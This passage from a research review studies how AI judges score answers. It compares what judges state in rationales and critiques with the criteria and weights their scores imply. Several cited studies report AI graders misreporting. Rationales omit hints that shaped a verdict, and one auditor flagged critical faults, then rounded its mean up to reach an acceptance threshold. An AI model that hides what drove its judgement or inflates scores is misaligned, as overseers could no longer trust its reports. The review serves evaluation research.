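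These figures probably overstate how often models hid an influence. The keywords include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which longer reasoning is more likely to contain. Young also counted a hint as followed whenever the model gave the hinted wrong answer, although it might have made the same mistake without the hint. But the results are strong enough to show that a model can leave a cue out of its explanation just after mentioning it in its reasoning. If nobody can read a judge's reasoning, its rationale would look the same whether the judge had no access to what influenced its verdict or left it out.

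In both cases, the judge may know the criterion even though its explanation omits it. GPT-4o may be able to recognize the clearer of two answers and still prefer the one dated 2025. The fact that its rationale leaves out the date doesn't show whether it can recognize clarity. That requires another test, such as comparisons without labels.

Padding, unlike a date, itself violates the criterion. If the judge writes that the padded exercise answer "repeats itself but is more thorough" and then gives it a 9, it evidently has some concept of repetition and has detected it. Either it failed to apply the value, or it used a different standard that gives thoroughness more weight. If it writes only that the answer is thorough, it may have missed the repetition or detected it and left it out.

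The order of the score and the rationale also affects what can be concluded from a mention of the flaw. A judge that gives the 9 first and then writes about repetition may have noticed the repetition only while writing the rationale. To rule this out, the experimenter has to ask for the rationale before the score. This may lower the score, because the judge then grades with the words "repeats itself" already in its context.

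## Asking the judge to find flaws in answers it has scored

If a judge's rationale does not mention the repetition in the padded exercise answer, the experimenter can learn more by asking the judge to list the answer's faults. Suppose the judge gave the answer 9 out of 10 and now writes that it states every benefit twice. The judge can evidently recognize repetition in this answer, so it probably doesn't lack the concept. It may still have missed the repetition while scoring, noticed it but failed to apply the value against it, or used a different standard.

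### Generation, discrimination and critique

The method goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which compared a model's ability to tell whether an answer has flaws with its ability to describe them. The researchers trained language models at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a text, answer yes or no when asked whether a summary has flaws, and write a critique that names a flaw. Each model learned all of these tasks together, so the researchers expected it to have the same knowledge available for each.

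To put the abilities on one scale, they measured how good an answer each one produces:

- **Generation (G)** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination (D)** is the quality of the answer the model keeps when it writes N answers and picks the one it rates least likely to have flaws.
- **Critique (C)** is the quality of the answer that remains when the model writes N answers and a critique of each, a person rates the critiques, and the researchers keep the answer with the least severe valid critique.

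N was 2 in the main experiments. The gap between critique and discrimination, called the CD gap, is D − C. A positive gap means the model can tell good answers from bad ones better than it can explain the difference in its critiques. The gap was positive for summaries, where it did not shrink as models grew, and for a type of logic puzzle. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a set of reading-comprehension questions.

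Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps came from how they measured critique. In the addition task, a critique names a digit and its correct value, and a program checks whether the critique is true. The researchers made the model write a critique even when the answer was perfect, but the program discarded any false ones. The program therefore supplied knowledge that the model may not have had.

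A simplified case shows how much this helps. One of two answers is correct and the other is wrong. Let H be the share of wrong answers that a procedure rejects and F the share of correct answers that it rejects. If it rejects both or neither, it picks at random. Then

Probability of keeping the correct answer = ½ + (H − F)/2

A discriminator that rejects 75% of wrong answers and 25% of correct ones keeps the correct answer 75% of the time. Suppose a critic finds the real error in 60% of wrong answers and invents an error in every correct one. The checker removes the invented errors, so F is zero and the critic keeps the correct answer 80% of the time. The critic appears to beat the discriminator, but without the checker it would object to every answer and do no better than chance.

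The people who checked critiques of summaries gave the model the same kind of help, but the gap was still positive. This doesn't prove that the model knew about flaws it couldn't express. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might rely on a cue instead, by recognizing the writing style of a particular human summarizer and guessing that this person's summaries tend to have flaws.

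The researchers were looking for knowledge that a judge shows in a yes-or-no verdict but not in a critique. A judge that gives an answer a score of 9 and then names its main fault shows the opposite pattern, because its critique shows more knowledge than its score.

### Bugs that a classifier misses

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found cases of this opposite pattern in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. Other models, including CriticGPT, then wrote critiques of the code, and contractors who had the description rated whether each critique pointed out that bug.

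The researchers also trained discriminators to classify code as altered or unaltered. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract what the model knows.

Indiscriminate complaining probably does not explain the 54%, because a critique had to identify one particular bug. The bugs were also difficult to find. The researchers had asked contractors to check that a critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts, though they did not strictly enforce this. The result shows that a failed classification is poor evidence of ignorance. However, because the critics and the discriminators were separately trained models, it does not show that a single judge knew about a bug and ignored it in its own score.

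### Errors that judges name and still under-penalize

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give examples of one judge both naming the error in an answer and scoring it. They collected 224 exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 mathematics problems, and had experts grade them step by step. Four AI judges received the problem, a reference solution with a rubric, and the student's answer, and were prompted to analyze the steps before assigning a score. For comparison, the judges also graded 224 answers that language models, acting as students, had written for the same problems.

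| Grader | Same score as the expert, student answers | Off by 2 points or more, student answers | Off by 2 points or more, machine-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |
| Second human grader | 82.0% | 0% | not tested |

*Results from Mao and colleagues. The second human graded 50 of the student answers.*

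The human graders agreed closely, so an ambiguous rubric probably doesn't explain most of the judges' errors. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least two points. In 26 of them the disagreement was about how heavily to penalize a mistake, in 20 about gaps in the logic, and in 18 about skipped steps or unusual presentation.

The paper describes four of Gemini's cases in detail. In one, the student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then use it in several later questions. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, so all the later work used the wrong function. Gemini called this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. In another case, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before calling it geometric, then left out a term when adding up a series. Gemini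 named both faults but gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the problem in these two cases lies less in detecting errors than in the policy for scoring them. Failure to notice the errors is a poor explanation, especially since the prompt asked for the analysis before the score. But the cases don't establish that the judge failed to apply a standard it held, either. Gemini justified its score of 11 by saying that it had given credit for valid work after the initial error, which is a different standard and one that many human examiners also use. To test this explanation, an experimenter could add a rule to the rubric that work on a wrong function earns nothing, then have Gemini grade the answer again. If the score stayed near 11, it would be much more plausible that Gemini was failing to apply a standard it held.

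Adding a separate verification phase to the prompt did not help. The share of scores that were off by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. The rise may be due to chance, but if the judge's main problem were careless reading, one would expect a large drop.

### How often judges do this

Mao and colleagues chose their four cases as illustrations, so two out of four is not an estimate of how often judges name an error and still over-score the answer.

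*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) comes closer to giving a rate. It tests an AI auditor on research packages that are designed for AI agents to read and have faults planted in them. For one type of fault, the auditor correctly flagged 22 of 23 as critical, yet the matching score did not drop to the level the rubric prescribed. The 22 counts flagged faults, not scores that stayed too high. This is still better evidence than Gemini's generous grading that a judge fails to apply a value it knows, because the auditor itself called the fault critical and the rubric specified how that should affect the score. In 17 of 23 packages, the auditor also rounded its overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper recommends that language models produce only the findings and that a fixed rule turn them into a verdict.

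*BadScientist* (2025) describes a similar conflict in AI reviewers, which often raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers but still recommended accepting them. These concerns are weaker evidence that the reviewers knew the papers were fabricated, because their accuracy at detecting fabrication was barely above chance. A reviewer that raises concerns about genuine and fabricated papers alike has not recognized the fabrication, and may be right to give its concerns little weight.

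Two published audits could be combined to measure how often a judge's explanation names a planted error but does not support the judge's score. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a judge's rationale and marks it correct only if it identifies the specific error that the experimenters planted. Naming a different error, or saying only that the other answer is better, does not count. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), an auditor decides whether a judge's explanation supports the score it gave on the same rubric item. Both audits are necessary because an explanation can also fail the second one by being vague.

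### False alarms

Suppose an experimenter has a judge score 100 padded exercise answers and 100 concise ones, then asks it for the faults in each answer. The judge gave the padded answers high scores, yet it reports padding in 90 of them. This is only weak evidence that it can recognize padding, because it also reports padding in 80 of the concise answers.

| Judge | Reports padding in padded answers | Reports padding in concise answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Share of its complaints that are correct |
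|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about nearly everything | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | 53% |
| Complains selectively | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 90% |

*Invented figures for equal numbers of padded and concise answers.*

The indiscriminate judge has shown little knowledge of padding. Its complaint raises the probability that an answer is padded from 50% to only 53%, and the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from roughly 0 to 20 points. The experimenter should also calculate d′ from the judge's scores on the same 200 answers. If that d′ is also 0.4, the critiques show no knowledge of padding that the scores lacked. The controls should also include long, informative answers, because otherwise a judge that calls every long text padded would look selective.

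*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on both correct and incorrect answers to mathematics, coding and general questions, so a model gained nothing by objecting to everything. Only large models did noticeably better than guessing. But the benchmark graded the final verdict of correct or incorrect, so a model could get credit for rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason.

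Planted faults allow a stricter test, though a long list of complaints can still inflate the result. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique was more likely to catch a bug when it made more claims, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. In one of their samples, CriticGPT's review of human-written encryption code describes at least one bug that doesn't exist. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, counts a success if any of the passages a model lists matches the inserted error, so an extra guess can raise the score but never lower it. An experimenter can reduce this advantage by allowing the judge only one fault per answer, or by reporting how many of its complaints were false.

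A critique can also point to the right place without identifying the fault. One summary in the study by Saunders and colleagues used "principals" instead of "principles". All five of the model's critiques pointed to the error, but only three gave the correct word. One of the others suggested adding an "l" and the other suggested adding an "a". The AI reviewers in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* did much worse under the stricter scoring rule because, although almost every complaint about a faulty answer named the replaced clause, many did not correctly explain what was wrong with it.

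A judge that criticizes an answer for padding should have to quote the sentences that repeat each other, because it can write "could be more concise" without comparing any sentences.

### What the request adds

Asking a judge for faults changes its task, so a fault it names on request is not necessarily one it noticed while scoring. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) measured how many of 145 planted errors two models detected when they wrote nearly 10,000 reviews of papers. With an ordinary prompt, the models found only a small fraction. A single sentence telling them to verify the paper roughly doubled detection, so they could evidently find many errors that they would have missed in an ordinary review.

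Asking "What is wrong with this answer?" may also cause false alarms, because it implies that there are faults to find. "List any faults, or write 'none'" should reduce them, but the concise controls are still needed because a judge may still treat "none" as an unhelpful reply.

Writing a critique also lets the judge do more computation. It can work through the answer sentence by sentence, whereas a judge that outputs only a number writes no intermediate steps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves before giving a verdict with the same judges told to output only the verdict. Verdicts given without an explanation were less consistent on both the easy and hard question sets. An experimenter who compares a bare score with a full critique may therefore be measuring the effect of extra reasoning. A fairer comparison would let the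 judge write a neutral description of the answer, about as long as the critique, before scoring it.

Even a second reading without a critique can lower a score. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The critiques seem to have helped, although the answers reviewed with them were also more likely to be faulty, because CriticGPT had reported a problem in each one. The equivalent control for an AI judge is to have it score the same answers again without asking it to find faults.

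Finally, the judge may really consider the fault it names minor. It might deduct one point from the exercise answer for repetition, which would explain the 9. The experimenter can ask how serious each fault is, but the request may distort these ratings too. McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT sometimes overstated severity. A judge that calls padding "serious" in a critique has contradicted its score only if it doesn't also call trivial faults serious. Including a few answers whose only fault is a misplaced comma helps show whether it does.

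### A fresh conversation or a visible verdict

The experimenter can ask for the critique in a new conversation that contains only the question and the answer, or in the original conversation, where the judge can see the score it gave. The experimenter can also ask for the critique before the score.

| Arrangement | What a correctly named fault shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, no score | The judge can detect the fault when asked | No evidence about what it noticed while scoring |
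| Same conversation, after the score | The judge can detect the fault with its score in view | It may defend the score, or take the request as a hint that the score was wrong |
| Critique first, then the score | The fault was in the judge's context when it scored | The critique may change the score |

Asking for the critique in a fresh conversation is the cleanest test of whether the judge knows the value, because no earlier verdict can influence the critique. If the judge can see the 9 it gave, it might play down the repetition to stay consistent with that score. Or it might search harder for faults because someone has questioned its verdict, much as the judges in Tapwal and colleagues' study changed most of their verdicts after a follow-up message.

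Invented figures illustrate the two effects. In fresh conversations, a judge reports padding in 85% of padded answers and 10% of concise ones, for a d′ of about 2.3. With its scores visible, the rates might fall to 40% and 5%, or rise to 95% and 60%. The judge has become reluctant to complain in the first case and too ready to complain in the second, but d′ falls to about 1.4 in both, so it is equally poor at telling padded answers from concise ones. An experimenter who looked only at padded answers would conclude that showing the scores had hidden the judge's knowledge in the first case and brought it out in the second.

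The experimenter can test whether the score influences the critique by changing the score. The judge sees the same exercise answer each time, with a record saying that it earlier gave the answer either a 9 or a 5. If it calls the repetition trivial after the 9 and serious after the 5, its critique depends partly on the number. The models that Saunders and colleagues trained always wrote critiques under a similar influence, because the text they were given already contained a "Yes" to the question of whether the answer had any flaws, even when the answer had none.

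Asking the judge for a critique before it scores comes closest to showing what it does with a fault it has noticed. Suppose the judge gives a padded answer, which states everything twice, a 9 in ordinary scoring but a 6 after writing a critique, while the concise answers keep their scores. A good explanation for the 9 is that the judge missed the repetition, since the score fell once the judge had noticed it. If the judge instead writes that the answer states everything twice, calls this a serious violation under a rubric that deducts three points for one, and still repeatedly gives a 9, it has failed to apply what it knows.

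## Comparing the criteria a judge states with the weights its scores imply

When a rubric deducts three points for repetition, anyone can check whether the judge deducted them. But many rubrics only name their criteria and let the judge decide how much each one counts. A judge that calls the exercise answer repetitive and still gives it a 9 may just think repetition hardly matters. To find out, the experimenter can ask the judge how much concision should count, and estimate from many of its scores how much it actually counts.

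### Three questions about padding

A judge that answers no to the general question "Should length raise a score?" has shown that it can state the norm, but not that it can recognize padding, because it had no padded answer to look at. "Does length raise your scores?" tests self-knowledge, and a judge that understands concision well could still get it wrong. "Which of these answers is padded?" tests whether the judge can detect padding in a particular case, much as asking it to find faults does.

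An experimenter can check the judge's reply about itself against its scores, and its reply about the case against the text. The reply to the general question can't be checked in this way. The experimenter uses it to establish which standard the judge professes, and can then compare the judge's scores with that standard as well as with someone else's.

Researchers can easily mistake answers to two different questions for a contradiction. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that language models state with the choices they make. One general prompt asks whether people put looks above money when they choose a partner. In the matching choice, the model plays Peter, who chooses between a very attractive woman earning $70,000 and an average-looking one earning $90,000. A model that says people care more about looks and then picks the higher earner hasn't contradicted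 itself, because the general prompt asks about people in general and the choice is only Peter's. Across all the prompts, the probability of following a principle differed between statement and choice by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of that difference probably comes from mismatched questions.

### Fitting weights to scores

Suppose a judge scores 200 answers to different health questions. The experimenter has put one false claim in half of the answers and padded half of each group, so there are 50 answers of each of the four types.

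| | Concise | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| One false claim | 5.0 | 5.8 |

*Invented average scores out of 10.*

Let F be 1 if an answer contains the false claim and P be 1 if it is padded. The experimenter fits the regression

score = b₀ + b_F F + b_P P + error

Because the four types are equally common, each weight is a difference between two averages. Answers with a false claim average 5.4 and the rest average 8.3, so b_F is −2.9. Padded answers average 7.15 and concise ones 6.55, so b_P is +0.6. If scores within each type have a standard deviation of 1.5, each weight has a standard error of about 0.21, and the 95% interval for the padding weight is roughly 0.2 to 1.0.

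The experimenter then asks the judge to divide 100 points between accuracy and concision, and it gives accuracy 60 and concision 40. On a simple reading of these weights, padding should lower a score by two thirds as much as a false claim does, or about 1.9 points, but it raises the score by 0.6.

That reading holds only if the false claim is as large a lapse in accuracy as the padding is in concision. If the claim could put a reader in hospital and the padding is one spare sentence, a judge could apply weights of 60 and 40 and still deduct very little for the padding. It is therefore better to ask the judge about the flaws the experimenter planted, such as how many points an answer should lose for stating everything twice.

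| Judge says padding should lower a score | Judge says padding lowers its own scores | Interpretation if padding actually adds 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Its scores depart from its stated standard, and it misdescribes them |
| Yes | No | Its scores depart from its stated standard, and it describes them correctly |
| No | No | It has a different standard and describes its scores correctly |
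| No | Yes | It has a different standard and misdescribes its scores |

A judge whose scores depart from its stated standard may be failing to apply that standard, or it may not be detecting the padding in the answers. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can have the judge rate each answer's concision, then fit a second regression that uses those ratings in place of the planted features. If padding doesn't lower the concision ratings, the judge isn't detecting it. If padding lowers the concision ratings but not the overall scores, the judge detects it but gives it too little weight.

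### What people can report about their own weights

Psychologists have also compared the criteria people state with the weights their judgments imply. In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies in which people rated many cases, each described by several cues, and then divided 100 points among the cues by importance. When researchers fitted regressions to the ratings, a few cues usually accounted for most of what the regressions could predict. People gave those cues too few points and gave too many to cues that barely affected their ratings.

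Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson went further in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), arguing that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and explain those judgments with theories about what would plausibly influence someone. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. In another experiment, people assessed a job applicant and reported what had influenced them. Their reports generally resembled outsiders' guesses more than the measured effects on their assessments.

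Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had measured influences by comparing the averages of different groups, which can't show that any particular person's report was wrong. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report accurately on what they are attending to during a task, and go wrong mainly when someone asks them to explain it later. Ben Newell and David Shanks reconsidered the stocking experiment in 2014. They argued that if shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better, position affected the choice only indirectly, and a shopper who said she had compared the quality wasn't really mistaken.

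The objection about group averages doesn't apply to AI judges, because the same model can score every version of an answer in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the others. An experimenter can therefore measure what influences that one judge. The point about the stockings still applies. A judge that gives padded answers higher scores because they seem more thorough may deny that length affects its scores, and the denial will be partly right.

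### Models trained to hold known weights

When people report how much weight they give each criterion, researchers can only estimate the actual weights to compare with those reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) chose which weights to give language models.

1. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos. The options always differ on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute gets a random weight between −100 and +100.
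2. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each agent's choices. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
3. Each model made 50 new choices for every agent, in separate conversations, and a logistic regression estimated the weights it was using.
4. In other conversations, the model reported how heavily it weighed each attribute. The researchers averaged ten reports.

The fitted weights followed the intended ones closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights the models reported correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Common sense can't explain this agreement, because the intended weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Without the training, the same models' reports hardly correlated with the fitted weights (0.10 and −0.01).

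A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they know of for people is about 0.80, from a study by Adam Morris and colleagues.

The training also improved the models' reports of weights that nobody had instilled. For 100 new agents, the models relied on their own ideas of what each agent would want, and the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is closer to how an ordinary AI judge works, but common sense could again explain the result. A model that picks a cereal for Jean Valjean and then reports how he weighs the attributes of cereal may draw on the same beliefs both times, without any knowledge of how it made the choice. Running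 the untrained model can't rule this out, because it has much the same beliefs.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way. Whether the models introspect matters little for auditing a judge as long as its reports are accurate, but reports with no link to the scoring process could become inaccurate when that process changes.

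### JudgeProfile

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted weights to 21 real AI judges. Each model compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first for an overall winner and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. The models compared one attribute at a time, with each pair shown in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. The researchers call the attribute comparisons "perception" and the weighting of them "prioritization".

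For each judge, let d be its list of attribute comparisons for a pair of answers A and B. The model is

Pr(judge picks A) = σ(b + w·d)

where w holds one weight per attribute, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In a version with only two attributes, code a win for A as +1 and a loss as −1, and suppose that detail has a weight of 1.2 and concision 0.5. If A is more detailed but less concise, and b is zero, the sum is 0.7 and the judge picks A about 67% of the time.

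Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data and found them very stable, with a corrected split-half reliability between 0.911 and 0.986. The weights of different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. When the researchers fitted all the judges to one shared set of attribute comparisons, the correlation was still only 0.575 and prediction accuracy was nearly the same, so differences in how the judges compare the answers' attributes don't fully explain why their weights differ.

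AI judges mostly agree about the attributes of the answers they compare. Pairs of judges agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose different winners and 91.9% when they chose the same one. These figures exclude two judges with severe position bias, and comparisons that changed with the order of the answers. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout answers. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found the other more insightful. These judges noticed the same differences and disagreed only about what makes an answer better.

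Agreement was lower on some of the most important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0%. Wrong weights may well explain why a judge favors a padded response, but when it favors a response with a false claim, there is still a serious possibility that it didn't notice the claim was false.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues don't ask the judges to state their weights. Gemma-3-27B's scores give more weight to empathy than to correctness. If asked, the model might well state the opposite priority, which would mean that its scores depart from its own standard. It might instead justify putting empathy first, which would mean that its standard is unusual.

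### Statements and scores from the same judge

No published study appears to compare the weights AI judges state when asked with weights fitted to the same judges' scores. The closest study tests whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own ratings.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They prompted each judge to consider how much each criterion should count in the question's domain, then give an overall verdict. When they regressed the verdict on the five ratings, the unexplained share of variance was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, rising to about 90% for DeepSeek when it didn't reason first.

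Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges depart from their own rubric. Some surely do, but the prompt invited the judges to choose new weights for each domain, while the regression fits a single set to all 500 questions, so a judge that followed its stated weights on every question would still leave variance unexplained. The researchers also recorded replies they couldn't parse as if they were "no preference", which adds noise. A low unexplained share wouldn't show that a judge follows its stated weights either, because the regression estimates whichever weights fit best, not the ones it stated. Researchers could test this more directly by having the judge write down its weights for each question, calculating the verdict that follows from those weights and its own ratings, and counting how often the judge gives that verdict.

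*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier study with the same five criteria, reports that style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, while conciseness scores correlated only weakly. This resembles Slovic and Lichtenstein's finding that people say they use many criteria but rely on few. But most of the models compared had nearly identical safety scores, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything, however much weight the judge gives the criterion.

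### Common opinion

A judge asked how much weight it gives each criterion may repeat what people usually say about good answers. That could be a fine reply to the general question of what makes an answer good, but it wouldn't show that the judge knows its own weights. If the judge's weights are fairly typical, repeating the common view is hard to distinguish from self-knowledge because both produce similar replies.

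JudgeProfile's figures suggest that a judge could predict its own weights fairly well by describing the typical AI judge, even if it knew nothing about itself. If the weights of every pair of judges correlate at 0.609, the average weights of 18 judges correlate with those of a nineteenth at about 0.77, which matches the trained models of Plunkett and colleagues. The experimenter should therefore subtract the average across judges from both the stated and the fitted weights and check whether the remainders still correlate. Alternatively, a second model could guess the judge's weights, like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's work. If the guess is as accurate as the judge's own report, the report contains no special information.

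### Wording and scale

Stated weights also depend on how the experimenter asks. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a model compare criteria in pairs instead of asking it for numbers. They ask which of the two is more important for the question at hand, presenting each pair in both orders. If the order changes the reply, the method treats the criteria as equal. Otherwise, it records the preference as a fixed ratio, α, which is the same for every pair. It then calculates the weights from the table of ratios.

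Suppose a judge puts accuracy above completeness and concision, and completeness above concision. Setting α to 2 gives weights of 49%, 31% and 20%, while setting it to 3 gives 58%, 28% and 14%, even though the judge's stated preferences are the same. Yang and colleagues want weights that make rubric scores agree better with human preferences, so they can treat α as a setting to tune. But because the stated weights change with α, a comparison of stated and fitted weights should rely only on their order.

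Forcing a choice can also produce a preference where the model has none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models, though not as judges, and found that how well their stated preferences matched their revealed ones depended on which replies they could give. When the models could reply neutrally or abstain while stating their preferences, the statements matched their forced choices much better. When they could also abstain from the choices, they often did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

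Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's stated preferences into its instructions while it made the choices, but this didn't reliably bring the choices closer to those preferences. The same test would be informative for a judge. The experimenter can add the judge's stated deduction for padding to the rubric and fit the weights again.

The scores also depend on the format. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models and found that changing only the rating scale could shift the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. In a separate task, more detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points. A uniform change in leniency changes only the constant b₀, not the weights, but if a judge gives nearly everything a 9 or a 10, its scores can't vary much and all its weights shrink. The experimenter should fit weights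 on the same scale the judge was shown when it stated them and, as with critiques, ask for the stated weights in a fresh conversation.

### Criteria that vary together

The weights in the worked example were easy to estimate because false claims and padding varied independently, but the two may be correlated in natural answers. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard error of the padding weight would grow from 0.21 to about 0.49, and its interval would run from roughly −0.4 to 1.6. The same judge could then appear to reward padding in one sample and punish it in the next.

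A judge's own ratings of the criteria are often even more correlated. Most of the criteria that Feuer and colleagues studied had rank correlations above 0.93. If two criteria are correlated at 0.93, an experimenter needs about 7 times as many answers to estimate each weight as precisely as if they were independent. With five such criteria, the experimenter needs about 11 times as many.

More data won't help if the regression has the wrong form. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that fitting a linear model can reverse a comparison between two groups of evaluators, so that the group that cares less about novelty seems to care more. The same could happen with padding if one judge deducts three points for it, but only from accurate answers, and another deducts two points from every padded answer. In a sample where half the answers are accurate, the fitted deductions are 1.5 and 2,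 so the second judge looks stricter. In a sample where 90% are accurate, they are 2.7 and 2, so the first does. Adding the product F × P to the regression shows that the first judge's deduction depends on accuracy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their logistic model, which also adds up attributes when judges may not. The high split-half reliability doesn't show that the model is right, because a wrong model can give the same wrong weights on both halves.

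### The halo effect

In psychology, a halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences a rater's scores on separate qualities. It is especially likely to mislead regressions that use the judge's own ratings. Suppose the judge favours padding and gives the padded exercise answer 9 overall and 8 for concision, while the short answer gets 7 for both. If this happens often, concision ratings rise with overall scores, and the regression gives concision a positive weight even though the judge is rewarding padding.

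Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect in an audit of essay scoring, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data. Twelve judges scored 1,400 English essays and 977 Brazilian practice essays, rating each Brazilian essay on five competencies in a single reply. The paper measures halo as the average correlation among a judge's five scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each competency.

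The planned comparison was between the judges' halo on the Brazilian essays and that of trained human raters on some of the English ones. The judges narrowly came out at or above the human range, but the two sets of essays used different scoring schemes. When Sunkavalli compared judges and people on the same scheme, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the human raters. The audit reports both results and doesn't settle whether judges show more halo than people. It did find that asking for each competency in a separate call cut the judges' halo by half.

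JudgeProfile's attribute comparisons are worth taking seriously because it used separate calls throughout and because judges that picked different winners still agreed on some attributes. If each judge had simply favoured its own winner on every attribute, these judges would have disagreed on nearly every attribute comparison. The low agreement on correctness could still be partly a halo effect, since a judge may well find the answer it prefers more correct. For padding, the safest course is to use the planted feature in the regression and keep the judge's own concision ratings as a separate check on whether it detects the padding.

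### Reading a criterion literally

A judge's stated weights could match its fitted weights exactly even if it interprets a criterion differently from people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the length of the text, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Some of that difference may be noise in the human ratings, but it seems likely that the judges mostly rated length, while people also considered whether the words were needed. Such a judge's stated preference for concision would match its scores, but it would penalize a long answer full of useful facts.

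In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a broader pattern that could have a similar cause. They gave identical criteria to three recent generative judges and to Jev, a typed decision model. On six of seven datasets with graded scales, all four scored below the human raters on average. The gap was widest for essays by learners of English, where people placed 36.3% of the ratings in the top two of five levels and no judge placed more than 4.2% there. Rounding accounts for some of this gap, because nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

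The top level for grammar in that rubric has a label meaning native-like. A judge that takes the label literally will hardly ever give that level to a learner, whereas trained raters may agree that a very good learner essay deserves a 5. Raters learn such conventions from training sessions and sample essays, and rubrics seldom include them. The judge's low score would then result from faithfully applying the written criterion, which differs from the standard the raters use.

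Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory because they inferred the missing conventions from the judges' errors. Shared tendencies from training or a general tendency to avoid top marks would also fit their data. Results from Perplexity's Decider, another typed decision model, are a problem for the account. Given the same criteria, Decider matched the human label on 51.0% of the essay ratings in one of its formats, about as often as the human raters matched one another (51.4%), so the rubric's wording does not force a judge to score low.

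They suggest adding sample essays for each level, or replacing the native-like label with observable features. If the judges' scores then rose to the human level, a missing convention would be a good explanation. They also suggest giving the same texts to untrained people. For the exercise answers, an experimenter could show people only the word "concision" and ask them to rate a short answer, a padded one and a long but informative one. If these people also mark down the informative answer, the judge has read the rubric much as anyone would, and the rubric needs a better definition of concision.

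## Splitting grading into steps to find which one fails

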